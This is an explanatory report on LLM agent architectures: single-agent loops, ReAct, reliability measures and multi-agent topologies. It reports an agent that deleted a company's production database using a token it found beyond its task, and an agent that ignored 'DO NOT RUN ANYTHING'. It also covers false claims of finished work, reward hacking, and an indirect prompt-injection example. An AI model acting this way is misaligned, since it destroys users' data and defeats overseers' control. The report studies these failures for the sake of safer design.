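# Single-agent, multi-agent and human-in-the-loop architectures for LLM agents

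## What an LLM agent is and how agent systems are classified

An LLM agent is a large language model (LLM) placed in a program that lets the model choose and carry out actions over several steps. The actions can be web searches, database queries, file edits or anything else the program offers. Unlike a simple chatbot, which answers a question and waits for the next one, an agent pursues a goal by requesting an action, reading the result and using it to choose the next action.

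In a single-agent system, one model instance does all the reasoning and acting. In a multi-agent system, two or more instances, each with its own input, work on a task and exchange or combine their outputs. A human-agent system gives people defined roles, such as approving a plan or taking over a difficult case, and can contain one or more agents.

### From text to action

An LLM is a neural network trained on very large amounts of text, and all it does is continue the text it receives. It reads and writes in tokens, which are often whole words and sometimes parts of words. Coursera equates one million tokens with about 750,000 words, but the ratio depends on the language. In an example from IBM's *What is a context window?*, a Telugu translation has far fewer characters than its English original but uses over seven times as many tokens.

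A prompt is the text that a model receives. According to *Forms of LLM-Integrated Applications from LLM-Chats to Autonomous AI Agent Systems* (Weber, 2026), it contains an instruction that sets the model's general behaviour (the "system prompt"), information about the current state (such as the conversation so far), and the task.

A model can read only a limited amount of text at one time. Anthropic's *Context windows* defines the context window as all the text a model can reference while it generates a response, including the response itself, and compares it to working memory. Each message, answer and tool result takes up part of the window. According to Anthropic's *How large is the context window on paid Claude plans?*, the newest models on its paid plans have windows of one million tokens, while models the page doesn't list have a default of 200,000 tokens, or about 500 pages.

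An LLM produces only text, so it relies on the program around it to carry out actions. It usually does this through tool calls, which Anthropic's *How tool use works* describes as a contract between the application and the model. The developer supplies a list of tools and specifies the format of each tool's inputs. When a tool would help, the model writes a structured request with the tool's name and arguments. The program reads the request, runs the operation and sends the model a new prompt containing the exchange so far and the result. The model then writes another request or an answer. This repeats until the model stops making requests or reaches a limit.

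In an example from Anthropic's documentation, a user asks about the local weather. The model first requests a tool that finds the user's location. The program runs it and returns "San Francisco, CA". The model then requests a weather tool for that city, receives 59°F and mostly cloudy, and writes its answer. The developer supplied both tools and left the order of the calls to the model.

The model requests actions, and ordinary code executes them. That code can record a request, refuse it or hold it until a person decides. The developer's control over requests depends on where the tool runs. Anthropic runs the code for tools such as web search on its own servers, and the developer's program usually receives the response only after the operation is complete.

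Authors disagree about how much of this machinery a component needs to count as an agent. Weber counts any prompt-and-response component, with or without tools. *A Survey on Agentic Security* (Shahriar, Rahman and colleagues, 2025) requires the model to plan, call tools, act in an external environment and adapt to the results. Weber's definition suits her purpose of describing many kinds of software in one vocabulary, but it makes every chatbot an agent. This report uses the narrower sense, in which the model chooses actions over several steps.

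### A formal description

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, give a definition that makes the count of agents exact. An agent system is a tuple

S = (A, E, C, Ω)

where A is the set of agents, E the environment they share, C the communication topology (who can send messages to whom) and Ω the orchestration policy. The policy settles how the system combines the agents' outputs and when the work stops. It also settles whether memory persists between rounds, and whether an orchestrator, an agent that splits the task and assigns the parts, can override the others. With one agent in A, the system is single-agent. With more than one, it is multi-agent.

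Each agent has four parts of its own: a reasoning policy, which is typically the LLM; a set of possible tool calls; a memory; and a decision function π, which maps the history of past actions and results to the next action. With hₜ for the history at step t, aₜ for the action and oₜ for the observation that follows it, one turn of the loop is

aₜ = π(hₜ),  oₜ = E(aₜ),  hₜ₊₁ = hₜ ⊕ (aₜ, oₜ)

The agent picks an action based on its history, and the environment returns an observation. The program appends both to the history, truncating it when it outgrows the context window. In the weather example, h₀ contains the user's question, a₀ is the location request and o₀ is "San Francisco, CA".

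Gao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Single-agent or Multi-agent Systems?*, make the same distinction using a directed graph, where the nodes are LLM agents and tools and the edges are the messages between them. A graph with exactly one LLM node is a single-agent system. Arunkumar, Gangadharan and Buyya (2026), in *Agentic Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, write the individual agent's loop as a partially observable Markov decision process, a standard model of decisions under incomplete information. Unlike the three short equations, their version states explicitly that the agent observes only part of the environment's true state and writes a reasoning trace before it acts.

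None of these formalisms has a symbol for a person. Kim and colleagues' tuple could include a human approver only as part of the environment or the orchestration policy. A classification based only on the number of agents will therefore put an agent that needs permission for every action in the same class as one that needs none.

### The axes on which classifications differ

Most classifications of agent systems use some combination of four properties: the number of reasoning loops, the topology, whether code or the model decides the next step, and where a person intervenes. The first two follow from the formula above. Topologies range from isolated workers that report to a common aggregator, to a star with an orchestrator at the center, to peers that communicate freely.

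*Building effective agents*, Anthropic's December 2024 guide for developers, distinguishes workflows from agents by what decides the next step. In a workflow, predefined code paths connect the models and tools, whereas in an agent the model directs its own process and use of tools. A program that sorts customer messages into refunds, technical problems and general questions, then sends each type to its own prompt, is a workflow because a developer set the branches in advance. Weber's survey expresses the same property as a count, the number of agent calls per task. The process fixes this number in a workflow, while a model determines it during the run in the more autonomous designs.

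A human's role in a system can change while everything else stays the same. Shahriar and colleagues classify systems by the number of agents and by their autonomy. They observe that a copilot and a fully autonomous agent may run on the same model. The two may differ only in whether a human approves an action before the agent takes it.

In *A Taxonomy for Autonomous LLM-Powered Multi-Agent Architectures*, Händler (2023) classifies systems by how much control the model has and how much the user has. He rates autonomy from 0 to 2. At level 0 the agents follow rules set by the system's architects, at level 1 they adapt within a framework, and at level 2 they organise the work themselves. A second scale, also from 0 to 2, rates "alignment", by which he means how far users can steer the system. (In AI safety the term more broadly means that a system's behaviour agrees with human intentions or values.)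 At level 0 the architects have built in all constraints, at level 1 users set preferences before a run, and at level 2 they can intervene during it. Händler applies both scales to twelve aspects of a system, grouped under task management, agent composition, collaboration between agents, and the use of outside resources. Each system therefore receives 24 ratings and can be flexible in some aspects and rigid in others.

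Händler graded seven open-source projects of that year, including Auto-GPT and MetaGPT, from their documentation, their code and his own trials. All seven received the top autonomy mark for breaking a goal into tasks, but six received the lowest for managing their communication protocols. In those six, the agents planned freely but communicated through fixed protocols. On alignment, no project reached level 2 on any of the twelve aspects, and four scored 0 on all of them. Zapier, a conventional workflow-automation tool that he added for contrast, had user-set preferences on seven aspects and hardly any autonomy. These are one researcher's marks for early projects and are weak evidence about current products, but they show why autonomy and user control need separate scales.

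Arunkumar and colleagues classify agent systems more broadly, along six dimensions: core components (such as perception and memory), cognitive architecture, learning, multi-agent systems, environments, and evaluation. Under multi-agent systems, they distinguish chains, stars and meshes. Most usefully for classification, they describe an industry shift from open-ended conversations among agents towards explicit workflow graphs, with the framework LangGraph as a leading example. The developer defines the states and the permitted transitions between them, can insert approval steps at chosen points, and leaves local decisions to the model. Because such a system follows a workflow overall but acts as an agent within each node, the distinction between workflows and agents is better treated as a matter of degree.

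### Weber's seven forms

Weber's survey, the most recent of the three, examines whether commercial labels such as "copilot" and "agent" reflect real differences in how systems are built. It describes seven recurring forms among 22 systems, based on vendor documentation and research publications. Two of the forms use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which the program looks up passages in a document collection and the model writes its answer from them.

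| Form | Architecture | Where the user intervenes | Agent calls per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLM chat | one agent with many functions | at each answer | one |
| Custom agent (a stored prompt for a recurring task) | one agent with one function | at each answer | one |
| RAG in the narrow sense | one agent with one function | at each answer | one |
| Agentic RAG (agents decide what to retrieve) | not determined | at each answer | not determined |
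| AI-enhanced workflow | fixed process with agents as steps | at optional checkpoints | fixed by the process |
| Copilot | router and workers | at the result of each action | two |
| Coding agent | reason-and-act loop | at the final result only | open, unbounded |

On this evidence, the labels do reflect technical differences. A copilot in Weber's sense operates an existing application, such as a spreadsheet or a procurement system, on the user's behalf. A router agent matches the user's request to one of several predefined tasks and calls the specialised worker for it. The user sees the effect of each step and can keep or correct it. When vendors moved to the label "agent", they also changed the design, so that the model now plans and executes several steps and the user sees only the outcome. Weber also found that the coding agents of four major providers share one design, a loop of reasoning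 and acting (covered in the next section) that hands parts of the work to subagents. A subagent is an agent that another agent starts, in a separate context, to do one part of a task.

The evidence for the copilot finding is weaker than the summary suggests. Weber compares nine entries labelled as copilots. The sources for four of them state the router-worker design. She inferred it or relied on her own inspection for two more, found no statement of it for another two, and found a different design in one, a research prototype for agricultural data. User confirmation or undo is documented for five of the nine. The two clear exceptions are both research prototypes, which fits her view that vendors use the word "copilot" more consistently than researchers do. She acknowledges the main limitations, which are that a single author did all the coding, much of the material is promotional, and the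 sample is illustrative and so can't show how common each form is.

The entry "final result only" for coding agents also needs qualifying. *Building effective agents* describes agents that pause for human feedback at checkpoints or when they meet an obstacle. A person can intervene in an open-ended loop, but whether anyone does depends on how the developer and the user set it up.

### What "hybrid" means

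"Hybrid" is one of the most confusing terms in this literature because its meaning varies. Outside the technical taxonomies, it often refers to people and agents working together. Kim and colleagues use it for a topology in which an orchestrator directs the workers, and the workers can also exchange a limited number of messages with one another. Gao and colleagues use it for a scheme that distributes incoming requests between a single-agent and a multi-agent system. Shahriar and colleagues use it similarly, for systems that typically route simple tasks to one agent and escalate complex ones to several.

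A sentence such as "hybrid systems performed best" can therefore refer to human oversight, message-passing or saving money on easy requests, and evidence for one of these claims doesn't support the others. To avoid this ambiguity, this report uses three separate terms. A human-agent system has defined places for people, a mixed topology combines an orchestrator with direct messages between workers, and routing is the distribution of requests between one agent and several.

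Computer scientists divided agents into reactive, deliberative and hybrid types long before LLMs. Reactive agents respond directly to what they sense, deliberative agents reason about goals using an internal model of the world, and hybrid agents layer the two. This classification describes how a single agent works internally, not how many agents or people a system contains.

### Boundary cases

In self-reflection, a model criticises and revises its own draft. Kim and colleagues exclude this from multi-agent collaboration, even though it can look like a conversation between two parties, because it all happens within one decision-making locus. In Gao and colleagues' graph, it appears as an edge from a node back to itself, so there is still only one LLM node. If the criticism comes from a second agent with its own context, the system has two agents. The second agent may see only the draft and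 none of the reasoning behind it.

A fixed chain of prompts is harder to classify. One call might write an outline, a second check it against criteria, and a third write the document. Counting model calls would make this a multi-agent system, and so would Weber's minimal definition of an agent, although she and Anthropic both classify the pattern as a workflow. None of the calls chooses an action, so under the narrower definition the chain contains no agents and "workflow" is the right name. If each step is an agent, the result is a multi-agent system with a fixed order. An example is MetaGPT, which passes a software project through a sequence of roles. Händler gave it the highest autonomy rating for managing task-related actions and the lowest for orchestration. The distinction matters for reading the evidence because Gao and colleagues' comparison of single-agent and multi-agent systems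 includes MetaGPT and similar pipelines, so its multi-agent results come partly from systems with a fixed order.

A main agent with subagents is a multi-agent system, even if the main agent starts a subagent through the same kind of tool call it would use for a web search. Weber classifies a reason-and-act agent as multi-agent if its tools include subagents. Unlike an ordinary tool, a subagent has its own context and makes its own choices within it. The names for this arrangement are unsettled. Anthropic's guide classifies the orchestrator with workers as a workflow, although the model decides on the subtasks during the run. Anthropic's developers later described their Research feature as an orchestrator with workers too, with a lead agent that starts several searchers in parallel. Weber places this feature closer to a planner-executor design because the lead agent revises its strategy as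 findings come in.

Weber describes a guardrail agent as one that screens other agents' inputs and outputs for breaches of safety, access or compliance rules, and can stop or change an offending action. She treats it as a cross-cutting concern, like logging or authorisation in conventional software. Developers can add one to any architecture without altering that architecture, and she leaves its calls out of her count. A strict application of Kim and colleagues' formula might count it as a second agent. Weber's treatment is more practical, since otherwise adding a safety filter would turn a single-agent system into a multi-agent one. Her treatment holds only for agents that do none of the task itself. A reviewer that sends code back with suggestions counts as an agent because it contributes to the result.

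## One model working in a loop with tools

The loop of reasoning and acting that Weber found in commercial coding agents comes from a prompting method called ReAct, short for "reason and act". Yao, Zhao and colleagues developed the method in *ReAct* (2022) to combine two techniques that researchers had mostly studied separately. In chain-of-thought prompting, a model writes out intermediate steps before it answers, but it can't check them against anything outside itself. In action-only prompting, it issues commands without writing any reasoning. ReAct lets the model write reasoning and issue commands in one sequence.

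### The reason-and-act loop

ReAct adds language to the set of actions an agent can take. A piece of written reasoning, which Yao and colleagues call a thought, changes nothing in the environment and returns no observation. The program simply appends it to the history, where it can influence the next action. With zₜ for the thought and the other symbols as before, one turn becomes

zₜ = π(hₜ),  aₜ = π(hₜ ⊕ zₜ),  oₜ = E(aₜ),  hₜ₊₁ = hₜ ⊕ (zₜ, aₜ, oₜ)

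The original experiments used Google's PaLM-540B, with a few solved examples in the prompt. For factual questions, the model had three commands. One fetched the first five sentences of a Wikipedia page, another found the next sentence containing a given phrase, and the third ended the run with an answer. The program also stopped a run after five or seven steps, depending on the dataset, because longer runs didn't improve the results.

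The gains on factual questions were modest. On HotpotQA, whose questions require several Wikipedia passages, Yao and colleagues found that ReAct answered 27.4% correctly, compared with 25.7% for acting alone and 29.4% for chain of thought. On Fever, which asks whether a claim is true, ReAct reached 60.9% and chain of thought 56.3%. Schemes that switched between ReAct and a majority vote over 21 chains of thought did best on both. ReAct had a larger advantage in a text-based household game and a simulated web shop, where it beat systems trained on thousands of examples by 34 and 10 percentage points.

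Yao and colleagues also read 200 of the HotpotQA runs. Invented facts or reasoning accounted for 56% of the failures with chain of thought and none of the failures with ReAct, which had access to outside information. However, 47% of ReAct's failures were reasoning errors, compared with 16% for chain of thought. In some of these runs, ReAct repeated the same thoughts and actions without making progress.

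*On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024) disputes *ReAct*'s explanation of its own success. It reports that performance in the household game came from the close resemblance between the prompt's examples and the task, rather than from alternating reasoning with action or from the content of the reasoning, and that even replacing words with synonyms could disrupt the results. This criticism applies to prompting with examples. When Yao and colleagues instead trained smaller models on 3,000 successful runs, ReAct went from the worst of four methods to the best. Current models are closer to these trained models, since, as Arunkumar and colleagues note, leading model families now have built-in reasoning whose length developers can adjust.

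### A small task in five turns

Suppose a library service asks an agent to correct its annual report. The service says that the number of visits in 2025 looks wrong and that the correct data are in a spreadsheet. It also tells the agent not to change the appendix, because the auditors have approved it. The program provides tools for searching the report, reading the spreadsheet and replacing a passage.

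1. The model reasons that it must first find the figure and requests a search for "visits in 2025". The program returns a sentence from the summary that gives 44,700 visits. It adds the reasoning, the request and the result to the history.
2. The model requests the quarterly figures from the spreadsheet. The program returns 11,200, 12,450, 10,900 and 12,850.
3. The model adds these up to 47,400 and concludes that somebody swapped two digits. It requests a replacement of 44,700 with 47,400. The tool makes no change and returns an error, because the number occurs in the summary, in chapter 3 and in the appendix.
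4. The model requests the full sentence from chapter 3, which says that visits fell by 3% from 46,000 in 2024. With the right total they rose by 3%. The model requests separate edits to the summary and to chapter 3, and the program confirms both.
5. The model searches for 44,700 again and finds it only in the appendix. It makes no further request and writes a final message, which lists the two changes and points out that the approved appendix still contains the wrong number.

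A script that replaced every occurrence would have altered the appendix and left in place the incorrect statement that visits fell. The agent avoided both mistakes because it read an error message and changed its approach. The model also decided when to stop. The program could have ended the run at a limit on steps, tokens or time, but it could not check whether the report was now correct.

### What developers add to the loop

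The basic loop becomes expensive over long runs because the model reads the whole history at every turn. If each turn adds 1,000 tokens, the model reads about five million tokens over 100 turns. Long tasks also require more than a growing transcript. *From Language to Action* (Chowa, Alvi and colleagues, 2025), a review of 108 papers, reports that single-agent systems often struggle when they must track a changing situation, use external memory and adapt their choice of tools at the same time. Developers commonly make four additions to the loop for such tasks.

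**Planning.** The model writes a list of steps before it acts and consults or revises the list later. This requires some extra text and can keep a long task in order. But the model writes the plan when it knows least about the task. A plan to "replace the figure and finish" would have missed the sentence in chapter 3. More elaborate planners, such as those Arunkumar and colleagues group under tree search, compare several courses of action before choosing one. They need more computation as the number of branches grows.

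**Self-reflection.** A round of self-criticism and revision requires at least one more model call. It can catch an arithmetic slip or a missed requirement, but it helps less with a mistaken premise, because the model reviews its work with the same training, and usually the same history, that it had when it wrote it.

**External memory.** The program stores notes, documents or past results outside the context window and retrieves some of them when needed. One early design, Generative Agents, ranks stored memories by how recent and relevant they are. Each retrieval takes time and tokens, and a stored fact has no effect if the search misses it. An outdated note can do more damage than a missing one because the model may treat it as current.

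**Summarising the history.** When the history approaches the limit of the context window, the program can have a model condense it and continue from the summary. Later turns then use fewer tokens, but the summary may omit exact wording, failed attempts and the reasons behind a decision. In the library example, the summary "correct the visitor total throughout the report" would keep the goal but lose the ban on changing the appendix. The developer can reduce this risk by keeping the original instruction word for word and condensing only what came after it.

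### Reliability over many steps

If a task requires every step to succeed, and each step succeeds independently with probability p, an agent completes an n-step task with probability pⁿ. When p is 99%, the agent's chance of success is about 80% for 22 steps, 50% for 69 steps and 37% for 100 steps.

Real agents depart from this formula in two ways. The first is that they can repair errors. In the third turn of the library example, a failed edit added one turn and did no harm. If an agent notices and fixes nine out of ten errors, a 1% error rate per step becomes 0.1%, and the chance of completing 100 steps rises from 37% to about 90%. Clear error messages, tests and reversible actions are therefore as valuable as a more accurate model.

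The other departure is that errors are correlated. A model that misunderstands a task will probably misunderstand it again on the next attempt, and one misreading can spoil many steps. Evidence for this comes from METR, an organisation that measures how capable AI agents are. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50% time horizon as the length of task on which the model is predicted to succeed half the time. Task length is measured by how long a human expert needs, not how long the agent takes. The 80% horizon is the same measure for an 80% success rate.

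To estimate these values, METR runs each model several times on each task and fits a curve to the results. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) gives the relation between the two horizons as

80% horizon = h × (1/4)^(1/β)

where h is the 50% horizon and β describes how steeply success declines as tasks get longer. For Claude Opus 4.6, the 50% horizon is 11 hours 59 minutes, while METR's figures imply an 80% horizon of only a little over one hour. The gap was similar for its predecessor, Claude Opus 4.5. According to Mordi, METR's earlier measurements put that model at 4 hours 49 minutes for 50% and 27 minutes for 80%.

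These gaps are much wider than independent errors would produce. If the number of steps grows in proportion to task length, the 50% horizon under the pⁿ formula is about three times the 80% horizon, whatever the value of p. The measured ratio is more than ten for Opus 4.5 and roughly ten for Opus 4.6. Length is therefore a poor guide to whether a model will complete a particular task, because the same model can fail some short tasks and complete much longer ones.

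In repeated trials on tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, METR found that an agent using GPT-5 (August 2025) succeeded every time on about a third of the tasks, failed every time on another third and had mixed results on the rest. If the agent had an independent 50% chance of success on every attempt, it would succeed six times in a row on only one task in 64. Running the agent again would help with the mixed third but do little for the tasks it always fails.

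Newer models succeed consistently at some tasks where earlier models had mixed results. METR lists six publicly available tasks on which Opus 4.5 did not always succeed. Opus 4.6 succeeded on every attempt at three of them, on 83% and 86% of attempts at two more, and on none at the sixth. Six tasks chosen because the older model had trouble with them can't establish a general rate, but they suggest that a new model can become reliable at some of its predecessor's problem tasks while still failing at others.

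The horizon figures should be treated with caution. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) describes a suite of 228 tasks, of which only 31 take eight hours or more. Excluding the publicly available tasks lowers the 50% horizon of Opus 4.6 to 7 hours 11 minutes. The model's occasional failures on very easy tasks also flatten the fitted curve. When METR counted every result on tasks under 15 minutes as a success, the 50% horizon fell to nine hours and the 80% horizon rose to over two hours, narrowing the ratio between them to little more than four. Part of the tenfold gap may therefore come from the method, but failures on easy tasks still matter to a user who needs dependable work.

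The time horizons of the newest models are even harder to estimate. METR has warned since May 2026 that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. It also publishes no 99% horizons, because these would require many more very short tasks. Its tasks are mostly self-contained software problems with automatic scoring, and agents have done worse on messier work.

### Characteristic failures

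An agent can lose an early instruction when its context is summarized, as in the appendix example. It can also ignore an instruction that is still in its context. Jer Crane, the founder of the software company PocketOS, cites a case from December 2025 in which a user of the coding tool Cursor typed "DO NOT RUN ANYTHING". By his account, the agent acknowledged the instruction and then ran more commands.

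A wrong assumption is harder to notice, because it becomes part of the history the model works from. If the library's spreadsheet had been an outdated draft, the model would have recorded 47,400 as the correct total and relied on it in every later turn. The last search would have missed the error because it checked only for leftover copies of the old number. In Yao and colleagues' review, uninformative search results accounted for 23% of ReAct's failures, and the model had trouble recovering from them.

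An agent can falsely claim to have finished a task because its final message is text like any other. For example, it can report two edits after making one, unless the program compares the message with the files. Automatic tests help, but an agent may pass a test without doing what the designers intended, which researchers call reward hacking. METR looks for reward hacking with language models, keyword searches and manual checks, and several people review the suspicious runs before METR publishes a result.

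Retrieved text also exposes the agent to indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page, document or tool result and the agent follows them as if they came from its user. Arunkumar and colleagues treat this as a central security problem for agents, which have to read untrusted material to work. For example, an attacker could add a comment to the library's spreadsheet instructing the agent to email the file to a stranger. The model receives the comment in the same context window as the user's request and may give both the same authority. An agent with no email tool and no other route to the internet couldn't send the file, even if the model tried to follow the instruction.

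Broad permissions make each of these failures more serious, and the best-known example from 2026 involved no attacker.

### The PocketOS deletion

PocketOS makes software that car rental firms use to manage reservations, payments and vehicles. It stored its data with Railway, a cloud hosting company. On 24 April 2026, an agent deleted PocketOS's production database, the live one its customers relied on. Crane published a detailed account, *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, about 30 hours later.

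The agent was Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6. During a routine task in the staging environment, a separate copy of the system for testing, it found that a set of credentials didn't match. It tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume at Railway, though nobody had asked it to delete anything. It searched for an access token and found one in a file unrelated to its task. PocketOS had created that token to manage web addresses, unaware that it also gave permission to delete data. The agent sent one request, and Railway's system carried it out without requiring confirmation. According to Crane, the deletion took nine seconds.

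The volume's backups also appeared to be gone, and the latest copy PocketOS could reach was three months old. People were arriving to collect cars from PocketOS's customers, who had no record of the bookings. Crane spent the next day helping the customers reconstruct reservations from payment histories, calendars and emails. Leib (2026), in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*, reports that Railway restored the data within 30 minutes of its chief executive and Crane making contact.

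Railway's account differs on some points. Crane wrote that every Railway token had unlimited authority. In the company's account, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab replies that narrower tokens existed, but concedes that the process for creating them didn't make the choice obvious. Abdelwahab also writes that Railway kept separate backups at another site. Its dashboard already allowed 48 hours to undo a deletion, but the older interface the agent used deleted the volume immediately. Railway has since added the same delay there. Both parties have an interest in who is blamed, but they agree that the token allowed far more than its purpose required and that the request took effect immediately.

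Written rules had not prevented the deletion. Crane says the agent was under instructions to avoid destructive actions, both from Cursor and in his own project's rules. One rule that the agent later quoted prohibited destructive commands in git, a tool for tracking versions of code, unless the user had asked for them. Read literally, that rule didn't cover a request to a hosting company. Crane concludes that such rules are "advisory, not enforcing" and that the limits belong in the systems that receive an agent's requests. The incident supports his conclusion, since a narrower token or a delayed deletion would have contained the damage whatever the model did.

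### What an overseer can see and stop

A single agent is comparatively easy to inspect. One trace records a run's messages, tool calls and results in order, and one program controls which requests go through. A person can interrupt the run between turns, but in the PocketOS case nobody could have reacted within nine seconds, so only a limit set in advance would have worked.

An agent's permissions are also harder to list than its tools, because an agent that can read files and run commands can use any password or token it finds. Whoever reviews its access therefore has to include the credentials it can reach as well as the tools the developer meant to provide.

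In the basic loop, the same model interprets the task, chooses the actions and judges the result. Its work gets no independent check unless someone adds one, such as a test, a human reviewer or a second agent with its own context.

The written reasoning gives an overseer useful clues, such as a stated intention to delete a volume. Yao and colleagues saw this as a strength of ReAct and showed that a person could redirect an agent by editing its thoughts. But the text does not directly record what caused an action. In Yao and colleagues' own sample, 6% of ReAct's correct answers came with invented facts or faulty reasoning. The 2024 critique found that the content of the reasoning did not account for ReAct's performance, which is another reason to doubt that the text always determines the action.

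In the formal model in Arunkumar and colleagues' 2026 survey, each action depends on both the written reasoning and the agent's memory. The survey describes actions as grounded in the reasoning, but that is an assumption of the model and doesn't show how much the reasoning influences them. An action could depend more on a retrieved document or a pattern learned in training than on the written reasoning.

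An explanation that an agent writes afterwards is even weaker evidence. When Crane asked the agent why it had deleted the volume, it answered that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the staging environment and had not checked. Crane called this a confession. The answer is plausible, but the model produced it in response to an accusing question, after the outcome was known, and it may be only a likely-sounding account. The request, with its token and the volume's identifier, is stronger evidence of what the agent did. Monitoring that relies on such records can catch a dangerous request even when the reasoning beside it looks harmless.

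## How tasks, messages and authority are divided among several agents

A single agent keeps the task, its history and every decision in one place. A developer who divides the work among several agents has to decide who receives the task, what each agent can read, who combines the results and who can overrule whom. Choosing a topology settles only some of these questions, because a topology specifies which messages are permitted and nothing else. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Nechepurenko and Shuvalov, 2026) treats decision authority, timing, the method of combining outputs and the rule for stopping as separate choices. Two systems with the same topology can therefore behave differently.

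Early multi-agent LLM systems left many choices about tasks, messages and authority to be settled in conversation. In CAMEL (2023), one model played a user who gave instructions and another played an assistant who carried them out. AutoGen, which Microsoft released the same year, let developers set up conversations among several agents, people and tools.

### Four topologies

Kim and colleagues compare four ways of arranging several agents. Suppose the library service wants to know why visits rose in 2025. The evidence is in branch records, an events calendar and a visitor survey, and three agents can study it.

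In the independent topology, every agent receives the whole question and answers it without seeing the others' reasoning or answers. An aggregator collects the three answers. In Kim and colleagues' version, it joins them without comparing them or taking a vote, so no agent can overrule a wrong answer. They chose this rule to isolate the effect of working in parallel. An aggregator that takes a majority vote could perform quite differently.

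In the centralised topology, an orchestrator receives the question and assigns each worker one of the three sources. A worker sees its assignment and its own tool results, and only the orchestrator sees all three reports. The orchestrator checks the reports, can start another round of work and writes the final answer. The developer decides whether the orchestrator can also override a worker's conclusion.

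The decentralised topology has no orchestrator. Each of the three agents writes an answer and sends it to the other two, then revises its own after reading theirs. After a set number of rounds, the agents choose an answer by consensus or a vote. No agent has authority over another, although two can outvote the third.

The mixed topology is the centralised one with some direct messages between workers. For example, the worker with the branch records might ask the one with the events calendar whether a festival explains a busy week in June. The orchestrator still writes the answer, but the reports it receives may depend on messages that weren't sent to it.

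An orchestrator with three workers needs three two-way links, the same number as three peers that all communicate with one another. An orchestrator with ten workers needs ten links, while ten peers need 45. This is one reason developers rarely let every member of a large team message every other member.

### Counting the model calls

Kim and colleagues give the number of model calls in O notation, which shows how a quantity grows but ignores constant factors. Setting those constants to one gives a rough count. In the table, n is the number of workers and k is the number of steps each takes in a round. The orchestrator leads r rounds, a debate has d rounds, and the mixed form adds p rounds of messages between workers. The example has three workers taking ten steps each per round, two rounds of orchestration or debate, and one round of messages between workers.

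| Arrangement | Model calls | Calls in the example | Average turns in Kim and colleagues' tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | k | 10 | 7.2 |
| Independent | nk + 1 | 31 | 11.4 |
| Decentralised | dnk + 1 | 61 | 26.1 |
| Centralised | rnk + r | 62 | 27.7 |
| Mixed | rnk + r + p | 63 | 44.3 |

The final column comes from experiments with other settings, so only the proportions are comparable. The formula for the mixed form seems to give too low a figure, because it predicts almost the same number of calls as for the centralised form, but the mixed teams took 60% more turns than the centralised ones. Elsewhere in the paper, Kim and colleagues give a different formula, (r + p)nk, in which workers take a full set of steps in each peer round. It gives 90 calls in the example, about 45% more than the centralised form, which is closer to the measured difference.

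The number of calls is a better guide to cost than to waiting time. If the three workers run in parallel at the same speed, the orchestrated team's 62 calls take about as long as 22 consecutive ones, because each of the two rounds takes only as long as one worker's ten steps plus one orchestrator call.

The number of turns also rises faster than the number of agents. Kim and colleagues fitted a curve to their average turn counts, and it predicts about 69 turns for six agents and 157 for ten. The averages come from teams of at most four agents, so the prediction for ten is speculative.

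These differences complicate any comparison, because a team that makes 62 calls may beat a single agent that makes ten simply by doing more work. In a fair test, both have the same total number of calls, so each agent in the team gets fewer steps. With a budget of 20 calls, a single agent can take 20 steps in a row. An orchestrator that runs two rounds uses two calls itself, which leaves each of its three workers three steps per round. Each worker may then have too few steps to search, read a result and correct a mistake.

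Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026) state in *Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration*, the journal version of their study, that they held compute budgets constant. The earlier version's appendix casts doubt on this, because it allows a single agent ten steps and three orchestrated workers up to 45 between them (five rounds of three steps each). They also report equal token totals, but their orchestrated teams achieved about a third as many successes per 1,000 tokens as the single agent at nearly the same success rate, which would be impossible if the totals were equal. The unequal budgets probably favoured the teams, so they make a single agent's wins in this study more convincing and a team's wins less so.

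Nechepurenko and Shuvalov instead fix the model, the tools, the prompt template and the maximum output per call, then report how much total computation each design uses. They also adopt an argument by Ao and colleagues (2026) that equal computation isn't enough for a fair comparison. If one system has read more documents than another, its better answer may come from the extra information rather than the division of labour.

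### The patterns that developers name

Developers usually describe a system by the jobs its agents do. Several patterns described this way have the same topology but differ in what the agents exchange and who makes the final decision.

In a router-worker system, the router sends a worker the type of task and the details it has extracted from the request. The agents are linked much as in the centralised topology, but the router has less authority than an orchestrator because it makes one decision and doesn't review the worker's result. The system gets stuck when a request fits none of the predefined tasks or needs two of them. A worker can't return a misrouted request unless the developer has provided a way to do so.

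Orchestrator-worker is the standard centralised pattern. In Weber's description, the orchestrator writes the workers' prompts, and a separate agent may combine the results. Workers report their findings back to the orchestrator, which is usually the bottleneck because it must write every assignment and read every report while they wait.

The planner-executor pattern adds feedback. If a worker finds that the visitor survey covers only 2024, it reports the problem and the planner changes the plan. This makes the system more adaptable, but a planner can keep revising without finishing, so the program needs a limit on rounds. In the hierarchical form, a top-level planner passes large parts of the task to intermediate planners, who divide them again. Each level handles detail for the one above it but also adds a hand-over, so reports of problems at the bottom reach the top late and shortened.

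In a role-based pipeline, each agent has a fixed role, such as analyst, writer or editor, and passes a finished document to the next, as in MetaGPT's sequence of software roles. This chain doesn't fit neatly into any of Kim and colleagues' four topologies, because each agent communicates only with its neighbours. The order of the stages determines authority, since the writer must work from what the analyst delivers. If the editor discovers that the analyst used the wrong spreadsheet, a strict pipeline gives the editor no way to send the work back.

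Anthropic's *Multi-agent coordination patterns*, an April 2026 guide for developers, calls generator-verifier the simplest multi-agent pattern and one of the most widely deployed. One agent produces a draft, and another has the authority to accept it or return it with objections. Anthropic recommends the pattern for output that must meet explicit criteria. Without such criteria, the two agents can exchange drafts and objections until they reach the program's limit.

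Debate is the typical decentralised pattern. The agents exchange complete answers with their reasons, so messages are long and each agent must read all of them. A debate can stall if the agents never agree, but early agreement can be worse. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov cite work by Wynn and colleagues (2025) in which pressure to agree suppressed correct minority views.

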